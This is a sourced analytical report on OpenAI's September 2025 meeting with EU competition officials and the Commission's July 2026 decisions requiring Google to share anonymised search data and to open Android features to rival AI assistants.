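# OpenAI's 2025 approach to EU competition regulators about Google, Microsoft and Apple

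## The meeting of 24 September 2025

On 24 September 2025, OpenAI representatives met with the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, to raise concerns about competition in artificial intelligence. They described how hard it was to compete with "entrenched companies", argued that access to important data was essential, and urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking customers in. According to press reports, they had Google, Microsoft and Apple in mind.

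In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, adopted two binding decisions about Google, one on its search data and the other on its Android operating system for phones. By then it was also investigating Google, Meta and large cloud providers. Showing that the Commission did these things because OpenAI asked would take separate evidence that its actions match OpenAI's request and that the request influenced them. Both points depend on what OpenAI told Ribera's office, and there is less evidence about that than headlines at the time implied.

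### Competition law and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission enforces EU competition law alongside the member states' competition authorities. Its department DG Competition handles cartels, abuses of dominance and mergers. Ribera has political responsibility for this work. According to the Commission, her tasks include enforcing competition rules faster and acting effectively under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a newer law for the largest digital platforms.

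The Commission can examine a platform's conduct under either law, but it has to prove much more under the older one. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits abuse of dominance but does not prohibit dominance itself. The Commission has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and prove that particular conduct was abusive. The company can contest each step, first before the Commission and then in the EU's courts, and cases often take years.

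Under the DMA, most of that argument is unnecessary. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper because businesses depend on its platform to reach users. The designation covers specific core platform services, such as a search engine or an operating system. Six months later, a fixed list of duties applies to those services, whether or not anyone has shown an abuse. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), prepared for the first review of the law, the DMA works this way because digital markets can tip durably towards one provider, and enforcement after the fact could not sufficiently prevent this on its own. By April 2026, seven gatekeepers had a total of 23 designated services, none of them a cloud service. The Commission is the law's sole public enforcer, but companies can also rely on the duties in national courts. To settle how a gatekeeper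 must meet a duty, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, which is binding but involves no finding of a breach and no fine. Both decisions of July 2026 were of this kind.

The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the EU digital regulators in the DMA High Level Group, notes that a gatekeeper's AI initiatives may fall under both laws if the company is also dominant.

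OpenAI met a commissioner's cabinet, a personal office of political advisers, rather than the department's case teams, which run investigations. Such a meeting can shape what a commissioner regards as urgent, and an adviser can pass a lead to the case teams. It cannot open an investigation or oblige the Commission to reply. A formal complaint under competition law has more force because the Commission must either pursue it or reject it in a decision that the complainant can challenge in court. Under the DMA, a rival may report a suspected breach, but the Commission need not act on the report. The Commission can also start a case under either law on its own initiative, so the lack of a complaint from OpenAI does not by itself rule out that the meeting had some influence.

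### What the minutes contain

There is a public record of the meeting because of a fairly new transparency rule. According to the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, two Commission decisions of 4 December 2024 require minutes of the meetings that commissioners, their cabinets and Commission managers hold with "interest representatives", the EU's term for lobbyists. The Commission's side writes these minutes as a summary, so the phrases that newspapers attributed to OpenAI are an official's paraphrase of its argument and may not be the words the company's staff used.

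*OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets*, published by the payments and technology news site PYMNTS, has the fullest quotations. The meeting's stated subject was "Competition policy and Digital Markets Act". OpenAI's representatives described how hard it was to take on established rivals across a "complex nexus of digital markets", ranging "from cloud computing to app developments". They asked regulators for "continued vigilance and timely action", so that companies like OpenAI could compete more easily and big platforms could not bring about "the lock-in of customers". They also told the cabinet that "access to key data is essential". The Apple news site AppleInsider also quoted a phrase about competition in the "dynamic and evolving markets" for AI-based services, and noted that the minutes contain no definitive conclusions.

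The quoted language is general, and two phrases are ambiguous. "App developments" might refer to the tools for building apps, the app stores that distribute them, or what an app may do on a phone. "Key data" is vaguer. It could mean search data, such as records of what people search for, which results they see and which they click. It could equally mean the emails and documents that people keep with a large platform, or material for training models. Linking the minutes to the Commission's later decision on Google's search data requires assuming that "key data" meant search data. The quoted passages also contain no request for a particular decision, no reference to a particular duty under the DMA, and no allegation that a given company had broken the law.

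The minutes do not name any rivals either; as PYMNTS pointed out, OpenAI is the only company they identify. The other names come from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025), which revealed the meeting on 9 October and opened with OpenAI's concerns about "potentially harmful conduct by the likes of" Google, Microsoft and Apple. Its source for the three names was anonymous. Other outlets repeated the names, some with more confidence than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI warns EU regulators about anticompetitive behavior by Google, Microsoft, and Apple* attributed them to a person familiar with the matter, but its headline presented them as fact. This repetition adds no independent evidence. The claim is plausible, and OpenAI's own publications independently support it for Google, but there is much less support for Microsoft and Apple.

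Accounts also differ on whom OpenAI met. A second PYMNTS article, *OpenAI Warns EU Regulators of Big Tech's Growing Grip on AI Markets* (2025), reported that the company met Ribera herself in a "hybrid" session, with some participants in the room and others online. The German technology site heise also described OpenAI as addressing its concerns to her. The better evidence is Ribera's published schedule of meetings, cited in Agence Europe's *OpenAI calls on European Commission to better regulate competition in AI sector*, according to which several OpenAI representatives met members of her cabinet (her staff). Foo (2026), in *EU antitrust chief meets Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon CEOs amidst AI scrutiny*, described Ribera's meeting with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 March 2026 as their first. This is consistent with the schedule but would not rule out an earlier meeting between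 Ribera and Altman's colleagues.

Press coverage documents no other meeting in 2025 between OpenAI and either Ribera's team or DG Competition. But eighteen months earlier, on 21 March 2024, OpenAI met Olivier Guersent, then director-general of DG Competition and so its most senior official. The evidence is a request for documents, *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024* (da Silva, 2025), which sought the minutes and all correspondence between the two sides. The request succeeded in part. The names of the released files refer to a meeting request from OpenAI's general counsel, its chief lawyer, and no minutes appear among them, perhaps because the meeting took place before the rule of December 2024. The topic of the meeting is unknown, but one obvious possibility is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which the Commission was then looking into.

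### OpenAI's public position

OpenAI responded on the day the story broke. Singh's *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (Reuters, 9 October) reports the company as saying that its arguments to the EU authorities had mirrored its public statements on competition in AI, particularly in the context of the antitrust investigations into Google. OpenAI added that the Commission was already examining how large, vertically integrated platforms (companies that own several layers of the business, from data centres to the apps people use) were carrying their existing market positions into AI, and that this work included a review of specific agreements between companies.

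That second remark bears on whether OpenAI prompted the Commission's work, since it places the company's approach after that work began. OpenAI had a motive for saying so, because the press had just presented it as the accuser of its largest investor, and it would have been more comfortable as one voice in an existing inquiry. Still, the Commission's calendar confirms the remark.

For these public statements, OpenAI referred Bloomberg to its newsletter of 5 August 2025, *Open Weights and Open Gates*. OpenAI had written it for readers in Washington while a US federal court was deciding on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly in search. OpenAI argued that the remedy should also prevent Google from using search to choke off competition in AI. It accused Google of dictating the terms of access to data and creating "distribution bottlenecks" in the routes by which products reach users. It also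 repeated the testimony of one of its witnesses, who had argued in court that spring that Android and default-search agreements shut out rival AI assistants before a person switches on a new phone, and that search and real-time information are critical inputs for AI products.

Three proposals followed, and they are far more specific than anything in the quoted minutes.

- On distribution, the court should bar a monopolist like Google from exclusive defaults, pre-installation deals and deals that favour its own services, on operating systems, browsers, mobile devices and cloud platforms.
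- On data, established platforms should either share the data from their large unrelated products or stop reserving it for the training of their own AI.
- On interoperability, meaning a rival's ability to use the same functions as the platform owner's own product, platforms should offer standard interfaces through which any AI model can reach necessary data, plug into apps and hand over tasks. OpenAI compared this to "a USB port for intelligence".

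If OpenAI told Ribera's cabinet what it had told Washington, these proposals are the best available guide to the meaning of lock-in and "key data" in the minutes. They are only a guide, because OpenAI addressed them to an American court and American policymakers, with appeals to America's lead in AI. They do not mention the DMA or any other European law, and they do not mention Microsoft or Apple. The phrase about "legacy platforms" could cover both companies, as could the hope that customers will choose which AI helps them "sift through emails and documents", but Google is the only company OpenAI named as an offender. OpenAI's account of 9 October therefore does not fully match that of Bloomberg's source. Either OpenAI went somewhat further in private than in public, or the source was stating explicitly what general remarks about large platforms implied.

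The American ruling came between the newsletter and the Brussels meeting. Fortune's *The Google antitrust ruling gives its AI rivals one big reason* (2025) reported in early September that the judge had ordered Google to share its search index and some user data with competitors, but let it go on paying device makers for prominent placement. Appeals could delay even the data sharing for years. By the time of the Brussels meeting, a US court had therefore ordered part of what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI could not be sure when it would get it. This gave the company an obvious interest in a second regulator, though nothing on record shows that the ruling prompted the meeting.

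### A complaint about one's partners

Commentators quickly objected that OpenAI was complaining about companies it profits from. ChatGPT is available through the large app stores, Apple has built it into Apple Intelligence, its suite of AI features, and Microsoft is a partner and shareholder. AppleInsider concluded that OpenAI wanted to "have its cake and eat it". Heise's *OpenAI sees itself at a competitive disadvantage* called it astonishing that OpenAI had singled out Microsoft, its close confidant and financier.

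This is a weak argument against the substance of the complaint. The EU wrote the DMA for businesses that depend on a platform while competing with its owner. The European Commission describes the law's fairness aims as "particularly salient" where gatekeepers both operate a platform and compete with the businesses on it. Apple chose to use ChatGPT, but that gives OpenAI no right of access to any other company's platform. OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft was already strained. PYMNTS noted that Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, competes directly with ChatGPT and that the two companies increasingly pursue the same business customers.

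Two other points in the coverage are harder to answer. heise observed that OpenAI was itself trying to keep people on its platform, with an instant checkout for shopping inside ChatGPT and a social feed for its video app Sora. A company can suffer from lock-in in one market and practise it in another, but regulators then have reason to ask whether a remedy would open the market or merely help a second large platform grow. The other point is OpenAI's size, which Singh put at more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users and a valuation of $500 billion, the highest of any startup. OpenAI might have grown faster still with equal access to phones and data, but after such growth, its claim that rivals hold it back needs evidence. The quoted minutes contain no evidence of this, such as a refused request for access, lost customers or figures.

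In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were renegotiating their partnership, and heise repeated a rumour that OpenAI planned to accuse Microsoft of unfair competition if Microsoft did not agree to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. The Brussels meeting could have been a move in that negotiation, but only if Microsoft was a target of the meeting, and the only evidence for that is Bloomberg's unnamed source.

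### What the Commission already had under way

The Commission was already working on competition in AI before the meeting. On 10 April 2025, it presented a paper to the AI sub-group of the DMA High Level Group. The paper described possible problems of contestability (how easily newcomers can challenge an established company) and fairness across the AI value chain, from computing power to the finished product.

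The sub-group's joint paper of December 2025 makes points close to OpenAI's. The sub-group's members worried that AI services rely on cloud infrastructure controlled by very few companies. They saw a risk that gatekeepers would build AI into their own products in ways that lock users in and discourage them from trying alternatives. They were more precise about data than OpenAI was in its minuted remarks, judging that records of how users interact with a service appear to be the key to competition in AI. But the regulators finished the paper almost three months after OpenAI's visit, so it cannot prove what the Commission thought in April, only that an inquiry into these questions had begun by then.

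The law requires a review of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) every three years, and the European Commission opened the first public consultation for the review on 3 July 2025. In its announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on the review of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the Commission asked whether the law was ready for new challenges, such as the rollout of AI-powered services. A separate questionnaire on AI followed on 26 August, according to the Commission's statement of January 2026, carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles in *Commission publishes summary and responses to the consultation on the ongoing review*. The staff working document gives 27 August, the day of the press announcement. The Commission counted more than 450 contributions in total, including 290 to the main consultation and 97 to the AI questionnaire.

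Many respondents made the same points as OpenAI. According to the European Commission's summary, the recurring themes on AI were interoperability, gatekeepers' preference for their own services, access to data and dependence on cloud providers. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of existing duties, especially the duty to let other companies' AI services work with a gatekeeper's operating system and the duty to share search data, both of which the Commission specified for Google in July 2026. A large number of participants wanted new rules for AI, while a smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, advised caution. OpenAI's call for "timely action" was therefore a common one, and when the Commission later acted on data and interoperability, it would have had many other submissions to draw on.

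The main consultation closed on 24 September 2025, the day OpenAI met Ribera's cabinet, and Eunews gives the same deadline for the AI questionnaire. The shared date is weak evidence that the meeting was linked to the consultation, since organisations with opposite aims also finished that day because it was the deadline. Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, and Apple (2025), whose first recommendation was to repeal the DMA, both dated their responses to the review 24 September. Open Future, a civil society group, submitted its answers on AI the same day (*Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, 2025). OpenAI may have timed its visit to accompany a written response, or the cabinet may have had a free slot.

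It is unclear whether OpenAI responded to the consultation. Slightly more than 15% of the responses to the main consultation were anonymous, and many businesses let their trade associations respond for them, so a list of respondents that omitted OpenAI would not settle the question.

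## Access to Google's search data

The minutes of the September 2025 meeting do not define "key data", but Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, had described the data the company wanted from Google when he testified on 22 April 2025 in the remedies phase of the US Google search case. The US Justice Department had proposed that Google give rivals its query data and its search index, the organised record of the web that a search engine uses to find results. Turley said access to both "would allow us to build a better index faster", according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025).

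Chatbots need a search engine because language models are limited to their training data and sometimes produce false information. ChatGPT got current information through a search partner whose name stayed confidential, and Turley described "a huge quality difference" between that partner and Google. OpenAI had therefore asked Google for access, but Google turned it down. According to The Information, the request came in July 2024, when OpenAI was building a search product called SearchGPT.

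Turley was particularly worried about the "long tail", the many queries that people type only rarely. Search engines learn which results are good partly from what earlier users clicked, and a newcomer has little click data for rare queries. In testimony reproduced in a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, Turley said that slightly more than half of ChatGPT use depends on such queries.

On cross-examination, Google's lawyer pointed to OpenAI's success. Turley agreed that ChatGPT had grown dramatically without paying anyone for distribution, and confirmed having written in a company document that ChatGPT had "what we need to win", but said the words were meant to inspire the team. This evidence shows that OpenAI was winning among chatbots, but OpenAI could still have been years behind in search. Turley also suggested that OpenAI would need five years to compete with search even if it had Google's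 index and results, and admitted to having consistently underestimated the problem. That is a better reason to doubt how much the data would achieve.

The judge, Amit Mehta, ordered some of what the Justice Department had proposed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September requires Google to give qualified competitors certain data from its index and on how users interact with results, but no advertising data. Google must also supply them with search results while they build their own technology. Mehta included AI companies so that Google could not carry its dominance in search into AI. In the opinion accompanying the final judgment of 5 December, also titled *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo as companies that would have no trouble renewing their qualified status each year. Google filed a notice of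 appeal in January 2026.

### Google's first offer and the EU case

Google had already been under a duty to share search data in Europe for more than a year when Turley testified. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival search engines, on request, access to data on what users search for, which results they view and click, and how the results are ranked. The terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the gatekeeper must anonymise personal data.

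Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. Its only licensee bought just a small sample. The marketing news site PPC Land, which reviewed most of the Commission's more than 300 pages of reasoning, explains why. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. By Google's figures, its privacy thresholds removed 90 to 100 percent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 percent of total query volume, because popular searches met them. The data was on average four and a half months old when delivered. A full quarter's data cost up to €9.9 million, and Google excluded chatbots from the programme.

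The European Commission opened specification proceedings (case DMA.100209) on 27 January 2026. It sent Google draft measures on 16 April, took comments until 1 May and adopted its binding decision on 16 July. Google must share data with eligible search engines from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), which announced this decision and another on Android, adopted the same day.

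### Why chatbots qualify

Google argued that a chatbot is a virtual assistant, which the DMA treats as a different kind of service. It said that people use chatbots for other purposes and that chatbots cannot handle "navigational" queries, in which someone types a site's name to reach it.

The Commission started from the legal definition of an online search engine, which is a service that lets users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites on any subject, and that may return the results in any format. A chatbot with web search fits this definition, and it can supply a link when a user wants a particular site. The Commission also looked at how such products work. A separate component crawls the web, indexes pages, and retrieves and ranks them, much as an ordinary search engine does. The language model then writes an answer using the retrieved pages as support, which engineers call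 "grounding". The Commission concluded that a search engine remains a search engine when a company offers it as part of a broader service. A chatbot without web search would not get access to Google's search data.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* also sets out conditions of size and trustworthiness that applicants must meet. Their search service must average at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. They must have offered search there for two consecutive years or, if founded less than two years ago, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies under EU sanctions and those controlled by a country that poses a serious cyber security or data protection risk.

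OpenAI would very probably qualify. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The two-year condition might have delayed an application slightly, because OpenAI was still building SearchGPT in July 2024.

### What Google must share, and on what terms

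Google must in principle share the data it uses to improve its own search engine. This includes the query as typed and as corrected, the user's approximate location, language and type of device, the web addresses shown, and the position of each result. It also includes the order of clicks, how long users looked at a result, and whether they returned to the results page. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in Google Search. The Commission regards Google's Gemini chatbot as another way into Google Search, but left the sharing of Gemini's data to later talks. Rivals will learn where an advertisement appeared and how users reacted to it, but not its web address.

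The data will arrive in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches took place. Each recipient can have access for up to five years, the length of time Turley thought OpenAI would need.

The price must reflect Google's cost of sharing the data, plus a return capped at Google's cost of capital. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value. As an exception, Google can add a margin when the recipient is large enough to meet the DMA's gatekeeper thresholds, one of which is a market value of €75 billion. This may affect OpenAI, whose valuation was several times that in October 2025. The percentage margin cannot exceed the operating margin of Google's search business.

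Recipients may use the data only to improve search. They can use it to rank pages better, decide which pages to crawl, interpret ambiguous queries and improve a chatbot's grounding. They cannot use it to train general-purpose AI models, profile consumers for advertising or systematically reproduce Google's results. OpenAI could therefore use the data to improve ChatGPT's search component, but not to train the underlying language model. Auditors may find this distinction hard to enforce because the rules allow recipients to train or fine-tune some models for search, including chatbot models. Recipients must first test that these models do not reproduce the data in ways that could expose users.

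### One query through the anonymisation steps

Google's old method would drop the record of a query such as "bus from dundrum to red cow" unless 30 signed-in users had typed exactly those words. The Commission uses this query as an example elsewhere in its decision.

1. Google removes the account name, the internet address, the device's identifier and the time of the search, keeping only the day.
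2. Software looks for personal details such as names, street addresses and phone numbers, then splits the remaining text into single words. Each word or detail must have appeared in the queries of more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. "Bus", "dundrum" and the rest would presumably pass. If the person had added a private phone number, Google would have to drop the whole record. It also drops unusually long queries.
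3. Google replaces the location with a statistical region, and checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day from the same region, in the same language and on the same type of device. They need not have searched for the same thing. An English-speaking phone user in Dublin would pass easily. Someone searching in Estonian on a tablet in rural Ireland might not, in which case Google would give only the country, or delete the record if the national group were still too small. Google also replaces exact viewing times with broad intervals.
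4. If the person went on to click a suggested query, or typed a longer version of the same one, Google links those records under a random number. It can link at most three. A search about an illness an hour later would arrive as a separate record.

Google then sends the day's records in random order. The group size of 1,000 is a minimum, and the European Commission expects 95 percent of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

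The second step matters most to OpenAI. The threshold applies to individual words and details, so a rare combination of common words can remain in the data. The Commission calculates that this step removes only 10 to 20 percent of distinct queries. Most of what Google's method discarded was the long tail of rare queries, which Turley had said OpenAI lacked.

Contracts address the remaining risk. A recipient must keep the data apart from its other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor checks the recipient's safeguards before the recipient gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

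### How far this meets OpenAI's wishes

The EU decision gives rivals no access to Google's index or its algorithms. OpenAI would get data on which pages Google's users see and choose, but would still have to find, store and rank the pages itself. The US judgment goes further in this respect.

| | What OpenAI sought | US judgment | EU decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Access to it | Certain index data | Not included |
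| Queries and clicks | Access to them | Certain user-interaction data | Included, after anonymisation |
| Google's search results, live | Access to Google's search engine | Included, largely on ordinary commercial terms | Not included |

Query data can partly make up for the missing index. If Google's users often click a page that OpenAI has never crawled, OpenAI learns that the page is worth crawling. This is useful because many large websites admit only a few companies' crawlers, and nearly all admit Google's. But websites can still block OpenAI's crawler, and Turley had testified that OpenAI could not match Google's leverage over publishers. The data will also be of little use for breaking news because it will be delayed by at least seven days.

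The EU decision also concerns Google Search alone, whereas OpenAI's newsletter of August 2025 had asked for data from platforms' other products too.

### Whether OpenAI drove the case

On the day the case opened, Google's competition counsel, Clare Kelly, objected to further rules "often driven by competitor grievances", Space Daily reported. By April, Google had told The Register that the investigation appeared to be driven "at least in part by OpenAI", which it accused of using the DMA to "harvest data from Google". The statement, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google May Have To Share Search Data With Rivals*, offers no evidence for these claims.

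The chronology is evidence against the claim that OpenAI prompted the case itself. According to PPC Land, the Commission told Google on 12 December 2023 that its data offer needed improvement, three months before OpenAI met the head of DG Competition and 21 months before it met Ribera's cabinet. In March 2025 the Commission asked for a week of Irish search data to examine Google's anonymisation itself. Google's data programme also had only one customer, which is enough to explain why the Commission acted.

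OpenAI's influence is more plausible on the narrower matter of chatbots. In September 2024, the Commission listed objections to Google's offer concerning anonymisation, missing results, delay and commercial terms. PPC Land's summary of that list does not mention chatbots. By the day the case opened, Crofts and Hirst (2026), in *Google to clash with EU over future of search*, were asking whether officials would use the DMA to give companies like OpenAI "a leg-up". Chatbots had thus become more prominent in the dispute during a period that included OpenAI's meeting with the cabinet, but also Mehta's ruling and the consultation on the DMA, both of which dealt with AI.

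The Commission's reasoning lists ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral Vibe as chatbots with innovative models that are worse than Google's at finding web content because Google has the search data. This shows whom the Commission expected to benefit, but not who had lobbied for access. The Commission consulted more than 20 outside parties before opening the case, and in May 2026 it met with Google and four market participants, whose names it redacted, to discuss anonymisation. OpenAI had an obvious interest in taking part, and it resembles one anonymous company in the decision that was building its own search engine to handle about 80 percent of its traffic. Turley had spoken in court of an "80 percent" that OpenAI had yet to reach. The match suggests that the company may be OpenAI, but 80 percent is a round number and other companies could have the same target.

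The consultation on the draft measures drew more than 140 contributions. In its *Consultation on the proposed measures for Google Search data sharing*, the European Commission told contributors that it would show their submissions to Google but would not publish them, so outsiders cannot use them to establish OpenAI's role. Google may therefore know more about that role than it has disclosed.

The decision describes Google's lobbying in much more detail. Google contacted more than 60 outside parties about the consultation, and at least 30 of them made submissions or approached the Commission, mostly with views like Google's. Google confirmed it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission said it had still judged every contribution on its merits.

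### Privacy and free-riding

Google's main public objection is that the measures endanger privacy. In a statement on the decision quoted by Fortune (2026), Google warned that Europeans' private searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without adequate anonymisation or users' consent. In April, it had said that its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named people under the draft measures.

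The Commission replied that Google's engineers had picked worst-case queries, had worked without the contractual and security controls that recipients will face, and had not shown that an attacker could target a chosen person or identify people in large numbers. The Commission also tightened the draft, raising the minimum group size in the third step from 50 to 1,000. Google's two-hour result therefore applies to weaker rules than those the Commission adopted, but it shows that the April draft could expose some people.

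The most serious danger is that someone could link a person's unrelated searches into a profile. Journalists and researchers did this after the internet company AOL released search logs in 2006, because AOL had given each user a constant number. In the Commission's own tests, attempts to link dissimilar queries did little better than guessing. Linking very similar queries was easier. The testers first reported a success rate of 20 percent for groups of 5,000 queries, but Google spotted that the correct figure was about 50 percent. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings. Google also criticised the tests for concentrating on English-language queries and on searches made the same day.

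A legal disagreement underlies this dispute. Google maintains that the data must be anonymous before it leaves Google's servers, so contracts cannot compensate for any remaining risk. The Commission counts contracts and audits as part of the anonymisation, following draft guidance that it was preparing with the EU's data protection board. The two sides also disagree about whose privacy Article 6(11) protects. The Commission reads it as protecting the person who searches, so a footballer's name can stay in a query. General data protection law still covers the people whom others search for.

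According to Gadget Hacks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the daily sharing of hundreds of millions of Europeans' sensitive data and argued that strong anonymisation greatly reduces the data's value. It noted that Google's filters had already excluded 99 percent of queries. Google's own figures support that number for distinct queries, but it applies to the method that the Commission replaced. The new method keeps most distinct queries.

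Google's other objection is that detailed ranking data would let rivals copy the output of its algorithms without making the same investment, which it called expropriation. The concern has substance, because rankings reveal something about how Google judges pages. The Commission answered that lawmakers had named ranking data in Article 6(11) because a gatekeeper's control of it keeps rivals out. It relies on the ban on reproducing Google's results, the delay and the five-year limit to push recipients to develop their own technology. Rivals added that the data is a by-product of people using Google, and that smaller search engines never see most rare queries. This is a good argument for a low price, since Google collects the data anyway to run its own service. It is a weaker answer to the concern about copying, because preventing that depends on how well the audits work.

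### Progress by late 2026

Google has published an application page with the new conditions. According to Google, licence agreements were to be available from 17 September 2026 and data samples from 16 November. The samples consist of a free file of 1,000 rows, an artificial dataset of up to 10 million queries, and 5 percent of the real data. Google also had to finalise the anonymised dataset by November and present its prices by January 2027. Because of the audit requirement, even a company as large as OpenAI cannot start downloading data as soon as it applies.

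PPC Land noted that both decisions of July 2026 were still open to review by the EU courts in September, and it interpreted Google's procedural complaints as preparation for a lawsuit. Google had objected to gaps in the case file and to the Commission's refusal to share minutes of its meetings with the data protection board. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend Google's duty to share the data. The Commission must evaluate the measures within two years and can reopen the decision earlier if independent tests show that the anonymisation is inadequate.

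## Access to users on Android phones

Even with better search data, OpenAI would have to reach people through phones whose software a competitor controls. About 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have a Google Android device, according to the European Commission. Android determines what other companies' assistants can do on those devices.

### How Android favours Gemini

Every app has to go through a phone's operating system to use the microphone, see the screen or open another app. Android normally keeps each app in a "sandbox", where it cannot read other apps' data or operate them. Google's assistant, Gemini, has privileges that rival assistants lack. Scott Morton (2026) describes the main ones in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

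Holding down the home button opens Gemini or Circle to Search, Google's tool for searching whatever is on the screen. "Hey Google" works on an idle phone because a low-power chip detects the phrase, and Google has not let other companies use that chip. Gemini can look things up across several apps through a central store of data on the phone. Android gives only the default assistant access to that store, and only one assistant can be the default at a time. Gemini can also carry out tasks inside other apps.

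A rival can still reach many users by offering its assistant as an ordinary app, but the app cannot do everything Gemini does. Google's security managers Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) point out in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day, and that phone makers give deeper access to assistants they have vetted.

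### OpenAI's account to the UK regulator

OpenAI's most detailed public account of the distribution problem is its 6 March 2026 submission to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a British proposal. The submission illustrates what OpenAI may have meant by "lock-in" in September 2025, but it was written more than five months after the Brussels meeting and does not record what the company told Ribera's cabinet.

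The CMA had proposed that Google show people a choice screen, a list of search services from which to pick a default. OpenAI (2026) wanted the rules to state explicitly that chatbots with search qualify. It objected that the CMA's criteria resembled those Google uses for its choice screen in the EU. Under the EU criteria, a search provider must be a distinct service and brand and cannot be a feature of another product. This is a difficulty for ChatGPT because search is one of its many functions.

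The CMA planned to cover only the search box on the home screen and the Chrome browser. OpenAI wanted a choice at every point where Google controls access to search, including Circle to Search, image search and voice search. It argued that even if few people use such a feature today, habits form quickly and are then hard to change. It also said Google should be responsible for making rivals' products work at each point, through open and well-documented interfaces. Google should not, in OpenAI's view, be able to use technical compatibility as a hidden test of eligibility.

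One of OpenAI's proposals would have helped it more than smaller rivals. The CMA intended to list about twelve services, five chosen for their popularity and seven at random. OpenAI wanted all of them chosen by popularity, which would have removed a little-known newcomer's best chance of being listed.

### The 11 features

The Commission opened its Android case, DMA.100220, on 27 January 2026, before OpenAI wrote to the CMA. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the operating system features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its system. The Commission published draft measures on 27 April and adopted its binding decision on 16 July. The decision covers 11 features, and Google may require certification for five of them.

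| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open over the current app and use what is on the screen | No |
| Wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Central store of app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
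| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration | Perform tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app as a person would, in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as screen brightness | Yes |
| Android's on-device AI models | Use them on equal terms with Google's services | No |
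| Its own on-device models | Install and run them on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Commentators give other totals. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, counts thirteen features in the draft and twelve in the decision. The draft had separate headings for proactive suggestions and for integration with Google's own services. The Commission now describes proactive suggestions as part of context-aware intelligence, and access to Google apps such as Gmail and Maps as part of structured integration, which leaves eleven. The commentary reaches twelve because it still counts integration with Google's services separately. An earlier Wolters Kluwer article on the draft, *All for one and one for none*, refers to nine features "already present" in Android, so that count may exclude functions that Google would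 have to build.

### Booking a taxi by voice

The Commission gives booking a taxi as an example of what rival assistants will be able to do. Someone who has installed ChatGPT and given it the necessary permissions might book a ride to a restaurant like this:

1. The user speaks ChatGPT's wake word. The low-power chip recognises it from a sound model that OpenAI has supplied, and Android opens ChatGPT.
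2. ChatGPT hears the request through the microphone. It finds the restaurant's address in the user's calendar, provided that the calendar app shares its data.
3. If the taxi app offers booking as a task, ChatGPT sends it the pick-up point and destination directly. If not, ChatGPT opens the app in a virtual window and taps and types its way through the booking, while the user does something else.

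Google can require certification for the calendar data and for both ways of making the booking, but not for the wake word or the microphone. An uncertified ChatGPT might therefore receive the request but be unable to carry it out.

Google must build the features into Android 18 and provide them by 1 August 2027. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028 at the latest, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. So for up to a year, people may have to choose between waking ChatGPT and waking Gemini by voice. The draft had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for most features.

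### Certification

Google may limit the five restricted features to assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. It must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and Google cannot add commercial conditions. According to Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, Google's own services must meet the conditions too. Developers can apply to Google or an independent certifier, and users can waive certification for a particular assistant on their own device.

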